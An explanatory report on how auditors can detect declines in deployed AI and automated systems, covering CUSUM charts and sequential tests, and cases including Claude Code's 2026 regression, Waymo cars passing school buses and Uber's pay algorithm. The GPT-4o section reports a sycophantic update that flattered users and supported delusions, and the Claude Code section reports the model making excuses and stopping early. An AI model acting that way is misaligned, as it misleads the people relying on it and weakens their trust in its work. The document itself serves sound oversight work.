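Suppose a system normally fails 4% of an auditor's tests, and the auditor wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 8%. A failure is twice as likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln(0.08/0.04) = ln 2, or about 0.693, to a running score. A success is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one adds ln(0.92/0.96), or about −0.0426. The score never goes below zero:

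new score = max(0, old score + 0.693) after a failure

new score = max(0, old score − 0.0426) after a success

If tests 5, 12 and 20 fail and the others succeed, the score stays at zero for four tests and rises to 0.69 on the fifth. Six successes reduce it to 0.44, and the next failure raises it to 1.13. After seven more successes it is 0.83, and the failure on test 20 raises it to 1.53. The chart signals when the score reaches a limit, here 4.5.

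Over 25 tests, the normal rate produces one failure on average and the score tends to fall by about 0.33, while the higher rate produces two and the score tends to rise by about 0.41. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results cannot push it low enough to hide a later decline.

A standard approximation gives the average time to a signal. It doesn't account for the last failure usually pushing the score past the limit, so the true times are somewhat longer. The table assumes 50 tests a day.

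| Limit | Average time to detect a rise to 8% | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 155 tests (3.1 days) | 2,200 tests (44 days) |
| 4.5 | 215 tests (4.3 days) | 6,400 tests (129 days) |
| 5.5 | 276 tests (5.5 days) | 18,100 tests (363 days) |

Raising the limit by one point delays detection by little more than a day and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. A simpler rule would raise the alarm on any day with six or more failures. It would take 4.8 days on average to detect the rise and would give a false alarm every 69 days. The chart with a limit of 4.5 detects the rise sooner and gives fewer false alarms.

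The method can't make up for a badly chosen panel. Claude Code's failure rate in January rose from 42% to 46%, also by 4 points. At 50 tasks a day, a CUSUM chart designed for that rise, with the same limit of 4.5, would take about 22 days to detect it, five times as long as for a rise from 4% to 8%. A few extra failures are hard to notice when a system already fails often. An auditor who wants early warning should therefore include many tasks that the system almost always gets right, although these tasks won't show a decline that affects only the hardest work.

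#### Getting the baseline right

If the true failure rate was 5% from the start but the auditor believed it was 4%, the chart would give a signal about every 29 days even though nothing had changed. This mistake is easy to make because, if 20 out of 500 baseline tests fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 6.1%.

A moving baseline creates a different problem. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* describes a method, developed for heart surgery, that compares recent operations with all earlier ones. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) warn in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* that updating the baseline this way can let small gradual changes go undetected, because each slightly worse result becomes part of the standard for the next. Chauvin and colleagues' hourly tracking of log probabilities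 has a similar weakness, since it compares each day with the day before.

An auditor also needs to revise a fixed baseline if the system improves. Suppose a new release reduces failures from 4% to 2%, and a later one doubles them to 4% again. A chart set to detect a rise above 4% will probably give no signal. Steiner and colleagues solve this by running a chart for improvement alongside the one for deterioration and re-estimating the baseline when performance improves.

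### Looking too often

An ordinary significance test gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the auditor uses it once. If the auditor runs a separate test on each day's results for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%. If the auditor instead tests all the data collected so far each day, the chance rises more slowly because each day's total overlaps with the last, but it still reaches about 19% after ten tests and 32% after 50. An auditor who keeps testing will eventually find a "significant" decline in a system that has not changed, and the result will look convincing if the auditor stops there.

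Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem, as did the sequential test that Brown and colleagues ran on insurance records. A simple anytime-valid test works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is still 4%. The auditor starts with one unit of play money, doubles it after each failure, and multiplies it by 0.92/0.96, or about 0.958, after each success. If the rate really is 4%, the average result of each bet is

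0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × (0.92/0.96) = 0.08 + 0.92 = 1

so the auditor can't expect to gain. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units to at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check after every test and stop as soon as it does, and the risk of a false alarm stays below 5% over the whole life of the test.

The logarithms of these two multipliers are the CUSUM scores, but a CUSUM total cannot fall below zero, while the money can keep shrinking. If the failure rate doubles on the first day, the bet detects the change after about 184 tests, or 3.7 days. If the system first runs normally for 1,000 tests, the auditor loses almost all the money and must win it back, which takes about 20 days after the change. An auditor could therefore use this test for a question with a known starting date, such as whether last Tuesday's release made the system worse, and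 a CUSUM chart for monitoring without an end date. With the chart, the auditor has to accept occasional false alarms in return for faster detection.

Hospitals have used a related method, the sequential probability ratio test, which also lets the user set the risk of missing a real problem. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* applied it to 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a doubling in the odds of death. Of 83 yearly results, the test flagged six from three hospitals, while the state's reports had flagged five from two hospitals.

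### When some cases are harder than others

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will lose more of them, so Steiner and colleagues give each operation its own weights. They estimated each patient's risk of death from factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function. If that risk is *p* and the chart is looking for a doubling of the odds of death, the scores are:

death: ln[2/(1 + *p*)]

survival: ln[1/(1 + *p*)]

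A death counts for more when the patient's risk was low. For a patient with a 2.5% risk, a death adds 0.67 and survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 50% risk, a death adds 0.29 and survival subtracts 0.41.

Steiner and colleagues tried this on 6,994 heart operations at a British hospital. Without the adjustment, the chart signalled at the end of 1994 that an experienced surgeon was doing badly, and in March 1995 that trainee surgeons were doing unusually well. Both signals disappeared after the adjustment, because the trainees had easier patients. With a limit of 4.5, the adjusted chart would give a false alarm about every 9,600 operations, or nine years at that hospital, and detect a doubling of the odds of death after 215 operations. A chart that added up actual deaths minus expected deaths would need 485 operations to detect the same change.

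The same adjustment would help with AI panels whose questions change. NewsGuard could estimate the difficulty of each new claim by testing it on older chatbot versions that are still available, then give more weight to failures on easy claims. Someone with no stake in the result has to make the estimates. Steiner and colleagues note that surgeons can exaggerate their patients' risks, even unwittingly, and so always appear to do better than expected. They also recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths behind every signal, because the chart doesn't show whether the cause was a careless surgeon, poor aftercare or a risk that the formula left out.

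### Shipman and Bristol

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) asked when statistical monitoring could have raised an alarm in two medical cases that led to public inquiries. The first was Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered patients for more than two decades before his arrest in 1998. The inquiry confirmed 215 victims and counted another 45 as probable. The second was the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where more babies than expected died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s.

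For Bristol, the answer was after the publication of a national register of heart operations for 1991, about four years before the end of the period they studied. For Shipman, it was 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and which doctors they compared him with. The method was the same, so the twelve-year difference came entirely from the choice of data and comparison. As a check, they also analysed a team of heart surgeons in London and found no significant departure from the expected results.

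Even an alarm at the earlier date would have come late, because Shipman killed his 65th victim in January 1986, just after the possible alarm, according to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004). The paper calls him only "theoretically detectable" in 1985, because nobody then had data on the death rates of individual family doctors. Suitable records went back only to 1993. Many AI products lack such data too. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the American medical regulator had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

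Researchers at Imperial College London tested CUSUM charts on deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors between 1993 and 1999. Twelve doctors crossed the limit. One was Shipman, and the other eleven had many patients in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so at the same rate the charts would have flagged almost 300 innocent ones. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend using such charts for screening, then investigating cautiously and looking for ordinary explanations first.

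The method can work with that kind of follow-up. Since 2007 the Imperial group has used CUSUM charts and routine hospital records to send English hospitals monthly alerts about 122 diagnoses and procedures. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, those alerts were critical in starting the investigation of Stafford Hospital, which uncovered severe failures in emergency care. The charts are more specific than the CQC's combined score for each trust.

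An auditor of AI systems will also want many separate charts. Dolin and colleagues warn that an average can hide a decline in particular groups of patients, and it can also hide a chatbot's decline on questions about medicines alone. But tracking 20 topics on each of 10 chatbots takes 200 charts. If each chart has a limit of 4.5 and receives 50 tests a day, the auditor will get about three false alarms every two days. Raising the limit to 8.3 reduces this to about one a month, but a doubling of the failure rate from 4% to 8% then takes nine days to detect instead of four.

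## What do users' complaints and logs reveal?

Users give an AI system far more varied tasks than any test panel does, so their complaints can point to faults that nobody thought to test for. But people also complain about prices and outages, and they may become harder to please while the system stays the same. Some users' software keeps logs of what the system did, which are better evidence than the users' impressions.

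### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began complaining that its work had got worse. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint that called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that her team had noticed the decline since February.

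The supporting analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), appeared under an engineer's username. It counted what Claude Code did in 6,852 session files between 30 January and 1 April.

| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files it had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
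| User interruptions per 1,000 actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The model also seemed to reason less before acting. The estimated median length of a block of its written reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny on 6 April. The analysis had linked the worst period to a change in March, when Anthropic started hiding the model's reasoning from users. Cherny wrote that this change affected only the display. He thought two other changes had shortened the reasoning. Since 9 February the model had set the length of its own reasoning, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. He defended the lower default as a good compromise for most users, but Anthropic reversed it the next day.

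Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes the decline to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Those left on the default |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Those idle for more than an hour |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between actions | 16 to 20 April | Those on the new Opus 4.7 and two older models |

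#### What the logs got right

The logs correctly showed that Claude Code had got worse and that it was reasoning less. They were less useful for finding the cause. Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March, and hidden reasoning first appeared in the logs on 5 March, so the engineer could easily blame the wrong change. Hiding the reasoning also removed it from the session files, so the engineer had to estimate its length from a code attached to each block of reasoning. The length of the code had closely tracked the length of the reasoning while both were visible, but nobody outside Anthropic could check whether it still did.

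The dates don't fully match either. Claude Code was reading 6.3 files per edit in the first week of February, 3.2 in the last week and 1.6 at the end of March, so about two-thirds of the fall came before any of the three changes on Anthropic's list. The change of 9 February fits the timing better. So does the release of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that month, and part of the baseline may come from the previous model.

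The engineer's own work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more in early March, spread over ten projects. The baseline data are also limited. The report's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in that period, compared with about 15,000 in the worst period, and most of the January logs had been lost. Claude wrote the report, and some of the report's evidence is weak. For example, a script caught the model making excuses or stopping early 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the engineer wrote the script in response to that behaviour, so the lack of earlier detections means little unless someone also ran it on the older logs.

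Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing reasoning at busy times. The report supports this by comparing reasoning length across hours of the day. After 8 March, the median length in the highest hour was 8.8 times that in the lowest, up from 2.6 times before. However, the highest median came from only 13 blocks of reasoning, recorded around 1 a.m. Without the hours that had fewer than 100 blocks, the ratio falls back to 2.6.

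Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account against its internal records, and that account changed over time. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Cherny's reply of 6 April didn't mention the bug that was still deleting the model's reasoning. Anthropic denies deliberately degrading its models but acknowledges that demand had stretched its computing capacity. Outsiders can't tell how much this influenced its decision to reduce the default effort.

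Other outside measurements were harder to interpret. The head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, so this is hardly evidence of a decline. Some users also cited falling benchmark scores. Techzine reported an objection from the researcher Paul Calcraft, who said that these scores came from different sets of tasks and that results on the shared tasks differed only slightly.

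#### Why the decline looked vague

Each change affected different sessions at different times. Someone who had set the effort to high would have noticed nothing in March, while a colleague on the default setting got worse answers. Later that month, the bug affected people who returned to a session after lunch but not those who worked without a break. Some users had both problems from 26 March to 7 April. According to Anthropic's dates, neither problem was active between 10 and 16 April, but the complaints continued.

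Averages would have hidden much of this. For example, if the bug had affected one session in five and doubled the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 20%, the overall failure rate would have risen only from 10% to 12%. Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic's own tests at first failed to reproduce the problems. Many of its staff used internal versions of Claude Code, and an unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The bug also appeared only after a session had sat idle for an hour, so an automated test that starts a new session for each task would never trigger it. MarginLab's daily tracker would also miss the bug if it works this way. The 25-word limit passed several weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it later ran a broader set of tests.

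The API was unaffected throughout, according to Anthropic, so an auditor who tested the same models only through the API would have found nothing. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that apparent declines in a model often come from the software or infrastructure around it.

### When users become harder to please

In the Claude Code case the users were right. But *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found that people can also judge models more harshly when the models haven't changed. The study used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt and see answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can prefer either answer, call a tie or vote that both are bad, and they see the models' names only after voting.

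The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Both models in each pair were fixed, either as dated versions that the provider says it won't change or as models with published weights. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Among votes for a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

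Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations for the rise:

| Possible explanation | Test | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Adjust for language, content and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Harder questions | Use only single, easy questions in English | 1.30 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Hidden changes to the models | Use only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
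| Changes to the website | Compare votes only between one change and the next | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different voters | Follow the same voter over time | 1.90 |

The most serious alternative explanation is still that people have learned to ask harder questions. The data contain only labels that another model assigned to the prompts, not the prompts themselves, and the labels may miss this change. The closest thing to a direct check uses prompts that recur often on the site. The estimated rise for these prompts is 1.61 points a month, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no rise at all. Following individual voters doesn't rule out harder questions either, because the same person may ask harder questions over time.

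The study is also limited because Arena's visitors chose to compare chatbots and may not resemble ordinary users. It identifies them by network address, which several people can share. Most of the votes (92%) date from 2024, and the typical vote came from a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months. The data end in August 2024, so the rate of 1.71 points a month may not apply today.

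Dissatisfaction rose without any change in the models, and an auditor doesn't need to know whether people became pickier or asked harder questions. The rise was also slow, which helps distinguish it from a sudden fault. At 1.71 points a month, dissatisfaction would rise by less than three points between early March and 20 April, when Anthropic fixed the last of the Claude Code problems.

### What a complaint count needs beside it

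The text of complaints can suggest what to test, but a rise in their number doesn't by itself show that the system has got worse. The number of users may have grown. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, so complaints could have risen sharply even if each user complained as often as before. Publicity also brings in more reports, as it does with medicines, and Laurenzo's complaint drew 293 comments within days.

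Complaints also cover many subjects. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit reactions to new models, paraphrases posts about Claude 4. In one, a user says the model struggles with instructions it used to follow. In others, users object to usage limits or the lack of a Windows version. An auditor has to pick out the complaints relevant to drift, count them, and divide the total by some measure of use.

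To allow for rising standards, the auditor needs a reference that doesn't change. Chen and colleagues found that 17 of 18 fixed models with many votes seemed to get significantly worse. They used votes on pairs without a given model to estimate how much harsher people became each month. Subtracting this from the model's own results reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

An auditor could use saved answers to check whether a product has changed or people have become harder to please. Each month, a group of people would judge some of the product's new answers alongside old answers to the same prompts, without knowing which were which. If the rejection rate rose over three months by 6 percentage points for new answers and 5 points for old ones, stricter judging would explain 5 points of the rise, leaving 1 point that could come from a change in the product.

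Some log measures, such as the number of files that Claude Code reads before an edit, depend on the task but not on the user's mood. The number of interruptions depends on both. Good examples can also matter more than the number of complaints. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible cases enabled it to find and fix the faults.

### GPT-4o and the flattering update

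In April 2025, users noticed a different problem within days of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

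The sycophancy in GPT‑4o was much easier to notice than the faults in Claude Code because a single reply could reveal it and OpenAI gave the update to all ChatGPT users within two days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users. OpenAI did not announce the update prominently because it expected a subtle effect, so users noticed the change largely from the answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update did well on standard tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response. The company also believes that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem, because people sometimes prefer an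 answer that agrees with them. User ratings can therefore improve while a system becomes riskier, and an auditor who saw only the average rating might have mistaken this update for an improvement.

### Drivers pool their records

A person's records can reveal more when combined with other people's. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) combines drivers' records to study how Uber's algorithms set pay in Britain. Uber drivers used to earn a set rate for time and distance, and the company kept a fixed share of each fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023, Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, and drivers can no longer see what the passenger paid.

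British and European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, 258 drivers requested their records and shared them with the researchers. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

When waiting time between jobs is counted, drivers' average inflation-adjusted pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one, and by that measure pay fell less, from £37.01 to £35.91. Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour.

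Uber had said its average share remained stable, and the records support this, with a mean of 25%. But the median share was 29%, and on some trips Uber kept more than half. It also tended to take a larger share of expensive fares, which a simple average of percentages doesn't reflect. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps 34% of the total (£17 of £50).

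Binns and colleagues also used the records to detect the change without knowing the pricing formula. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips to predict pay in the next, and scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. A model trained on 2023 then scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay had become predictable again under the new rules. A model trained on 2019 also predicted 2020 pay poorly, scoring −0.05, probably because of the pandemic, so a sudden drop in the score doesn't prove that the company has changed its algorithm.

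As with Claude Code, a change in the records could have looked like a change in the system. From February 2022 to February 2023, the field that normally held the passenger's fare seemed to contain something else. Binns and colleagues discovered this by checking the figures with drivers, and excluded that year when calculating Uber's share.

The 258 drivers are a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 in Britain, and those with complaints may have been more likely to take part in the study. Binns and colleagues also can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing on hourly pay from changes in passenger demand or the number of drivers. Getting the data often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The study came out in June 2025, 28 months after dynamic pricing began in London.

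Claude Code users could pool their records faster, because the session files are already on their own computers. They could share only counts, such as files read per edit, and keep their code private. One engineer's logs couldn't show whether Claude Code or the engineer's work had changed, but a hundred teams are unlikely to all change their work in the same week. If files read per edit fell in March among teams on the default effort but not among those that had chosen high effort, that would suggest the default was the cause.

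## What do public and third-party records reveal?

Auditors can look for drift in records that people mostly keep for other reasons, such as school districts' footage of traffic offences, hospital patients' charts, regulators' accident reports, and view counts on social media posts. The main difficulty is that the number of recorded failures depends on how hard people look for them as well as on how often the system fails.

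### Cameras on school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. In 2024, the school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who don't stop, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor's software picks out possible violations, the contractor's staff filter them, and the district's police decide whether to issue a ticket, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Tickets go to the vehicle's owner, so Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, receives the tickets for its driverless taxis.

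Austin's school district had footage of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses before it started looking for the problem. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and the Austin district then reviewed its own footage. Its bus drivers had reported nothing, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

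The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation on 17 October. On 24 November its head of defects investigation emailed Waymo about the Austin cases to ask whether the company had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo explained the fault on 10 December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September. Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected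 cars between 5 and 17 November. Outsiders therefore had evidence of the fault within weeks of the release.

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later, so its list omits at least seven of the 19 violations the district counted in Austin. Some of those may have happened before the faulty release was widely in use. The district's transport director also said that some cars didn't stop before reaching the bus, whereas the recall concerns cars that were stopping or had stopped. If the violations had several causes, fixing one would leave the others in place.

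#### Did the repair work?

On 20 November the district told Waymo that five violations had occurred since 5 November, when Waymo said its updates were in place. But Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November, and the last filmed violation was on 14 November, so some or all of the cars involved may have been running the old software. An auditor who can't check each car's software version should count violations during the rollout separately.

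The district recorded five more violations by 12 January. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that one of these had happened by 5 December, and Fox 7 Austin dates the other four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. For the table, we assume that the undated violation happened after 17 November and that schools closed for one week at Thanksgiving and two at Christmas.

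| Period | Violations | School days | Violations per ten school days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix (19 August to 4 November) | 14 | about 55 | 2.5 |
| Rollout (5 to 17 November) | 5 | about 9 | 5.6 |
| After the fix (18 November to 12 January) | 5 | about 25 | 2.0 |

Waymo's school bus violations fell from about 1.3 a week before the fix to 0.6 a week after it, but much of that drop came from the holidays, when few school buses were running. Per school day, violations fell by only about a fifth. If the fix had done nothing, a drop at least that large would still occur by chance about four times in ten. The figures also don't show how often Waymo's cars met a school bus in each period.

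The violation on 12 January had a cause that the November fix could not have addressed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The camera recorded a violation whatever the cause, so it is useful for checking whether the danger has gone, but investigators needed other evidence to find out why the car had moved.

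Waymo and the district also ran a four-hour joint test in early December with two cars and seven buses. The transport director said two or three more violations followed. A test that short can easily miss a rare fault. If a car wrongly passes one bus in 500, a test with 100 encounters has only an 18% chance of detecting the fault.

#### The second federal investigation

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to the agency happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the fix failed.

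The rate of Waymo school bus incidents could have fallen sharply after the fix even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after it, because that period was much longer. For example, if NHTSA knew of 40 incidents in the 13 weeks before the fix and 60 in the 50 weeks after it, 60% would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 3.1 a week to 1.2. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA withheld the totals as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on the agency's filing.

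Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. April and May alone have more than 30 school days. If violations in Austin had continued at two per ten school days, we would expect about six in 30 school days, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400. So if Waymo's statement is accurate and its cars were still encountering Austin's buses, their behaviour probably did improve, though months after the November fix. By the same reasoning, a period without failures after a repair becomes convincing at the usual 5% level once the old rate would have produced about three. An auditor would have to wait 15 school days for that here.

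A lack of citations is weaker evidence in places without cameras. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by late January 2026. But many districts may record none because they don't film passing cars. NHTSA thought early on that there had probably been other incidents. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding two million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

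#### Are the cars worse than human drivers?

Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of them. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. That may be true, but Waymo has not published the exact number of encounters, and the district doesn't know how often human drivers encounter a stopped bus.

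The district's police say that about 98% of ticketed drivers didn't get a second ticket that semester, while Waymo got many. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a person drives one car and may meet only a few stopped buses in a semester, while Waymo receives the tickets for a whole fleet. It does show a real difference, though, because a software fault can recur in every car until the company fixes it, whereas a ticket corrects at most one driver's habits.

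Waymo's parking tickets in Austin show the same kind of repetition. Of the 83 it had received since 2024, 64 involved tow-away zones, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo’s driverless cars keep getting parking tickets in Austin*. To show drift, an auditor would need the date of each ticket and the number of trips, because the same total could come from a problem that is growing, shrinking or already solved.

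### Crash reports that companies must file

A Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in June 2021 requires companies to report certain US crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, or driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. The order applies if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed.

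An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes and narrowed what they must report. If a car using driver assistance has to be towed, its maker no longer has to report the crash unless it also killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving, companies must include minor crashes in a monthly report only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000.

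An auditor who compares totals from before and after June 2025 will therefore find fewer reported crashes even if the cars crash just as often. If 20 of a company's 100 yearly crashes were scrapes costing less than $1,000, its reported total would drop to 80. To make a fair comparison, the auditor would have to apply the new rules to the old reports, or count only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an airbag went off.

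The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* gives national totals for automated driving of 118 crashes in January 2026, 88 in February and 31 in March. This drop may not mean the cars became safer, because companies may have driven fewer miles and the March total may have left out reports that had not yet arrived. Crash counts can also rise while the crash rate falls. If a fleet has 60 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 90 in 20 million the next, it has 50% more crashes, but its rate has fallen by a quarter, from 6 per million miles to 4.5.

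Even a rate per mile may use the wrong denominator. Most of Waymo's miles involve no school bus, so a company could lower its school-bus violations per mile by moving its cars from suburbs to motorways, without improving how they drive around buses. An auditor interested in one hazard needs to know how often the cars encounter it.

The number of crashes a company reports also depends on how many it learns about. When NHTSA published its first batch of driver-assistance crashes in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they automatically sent the company data about crashes, while other makers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these totals. It later found that Tesla's data had gaps too, since the company mostly received data about crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device,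 and airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that American police record.

Details of individual crashes can be more useful than the total because they can show what the crashes have in common, even when the number of miles driven is unknown. NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Avride after 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas, all with a human monitor in the car. Investigators watched video of each crash and saw Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for cars ahead and hitting stationary objects.

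#### Crashes after Tesla's recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen the warnings that keep drivers attentive while Autopilot is on. NHTSA opened a recall query the following April because cars with the new software had crashed and the agency's early tests had raised concerns. In May 2024, the agency told Tesla it had identified 20 such crashes. It also noted that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it.

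Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove that the recall failed, since no warning would prevent every crash. To measure the recall's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many miles were driven on Autopilot before and after the update, and only Tesla has those figures. The fact that part of the remedy was optional is better evidence of a weakness, because NHTSA could establish it without crash or mileage counts. An auditor checking a repair should therefore ask whether it reached the system, whether users can switch it off, and whether the failures have become rarer.

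### Hospitals' own records

Hospitals can check an AI system's predictions against what later happened to each patient. In the best-known example, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), University of Michigan researchers examined 38,455 stays at their own hospital. They found an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

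Comparing this 0.63 with the new version's results in the 2026 study would overstate the improvement, because the old version also did better in that study than it had at Michigan. Different patients and different definitions of sepsis can both change the result.

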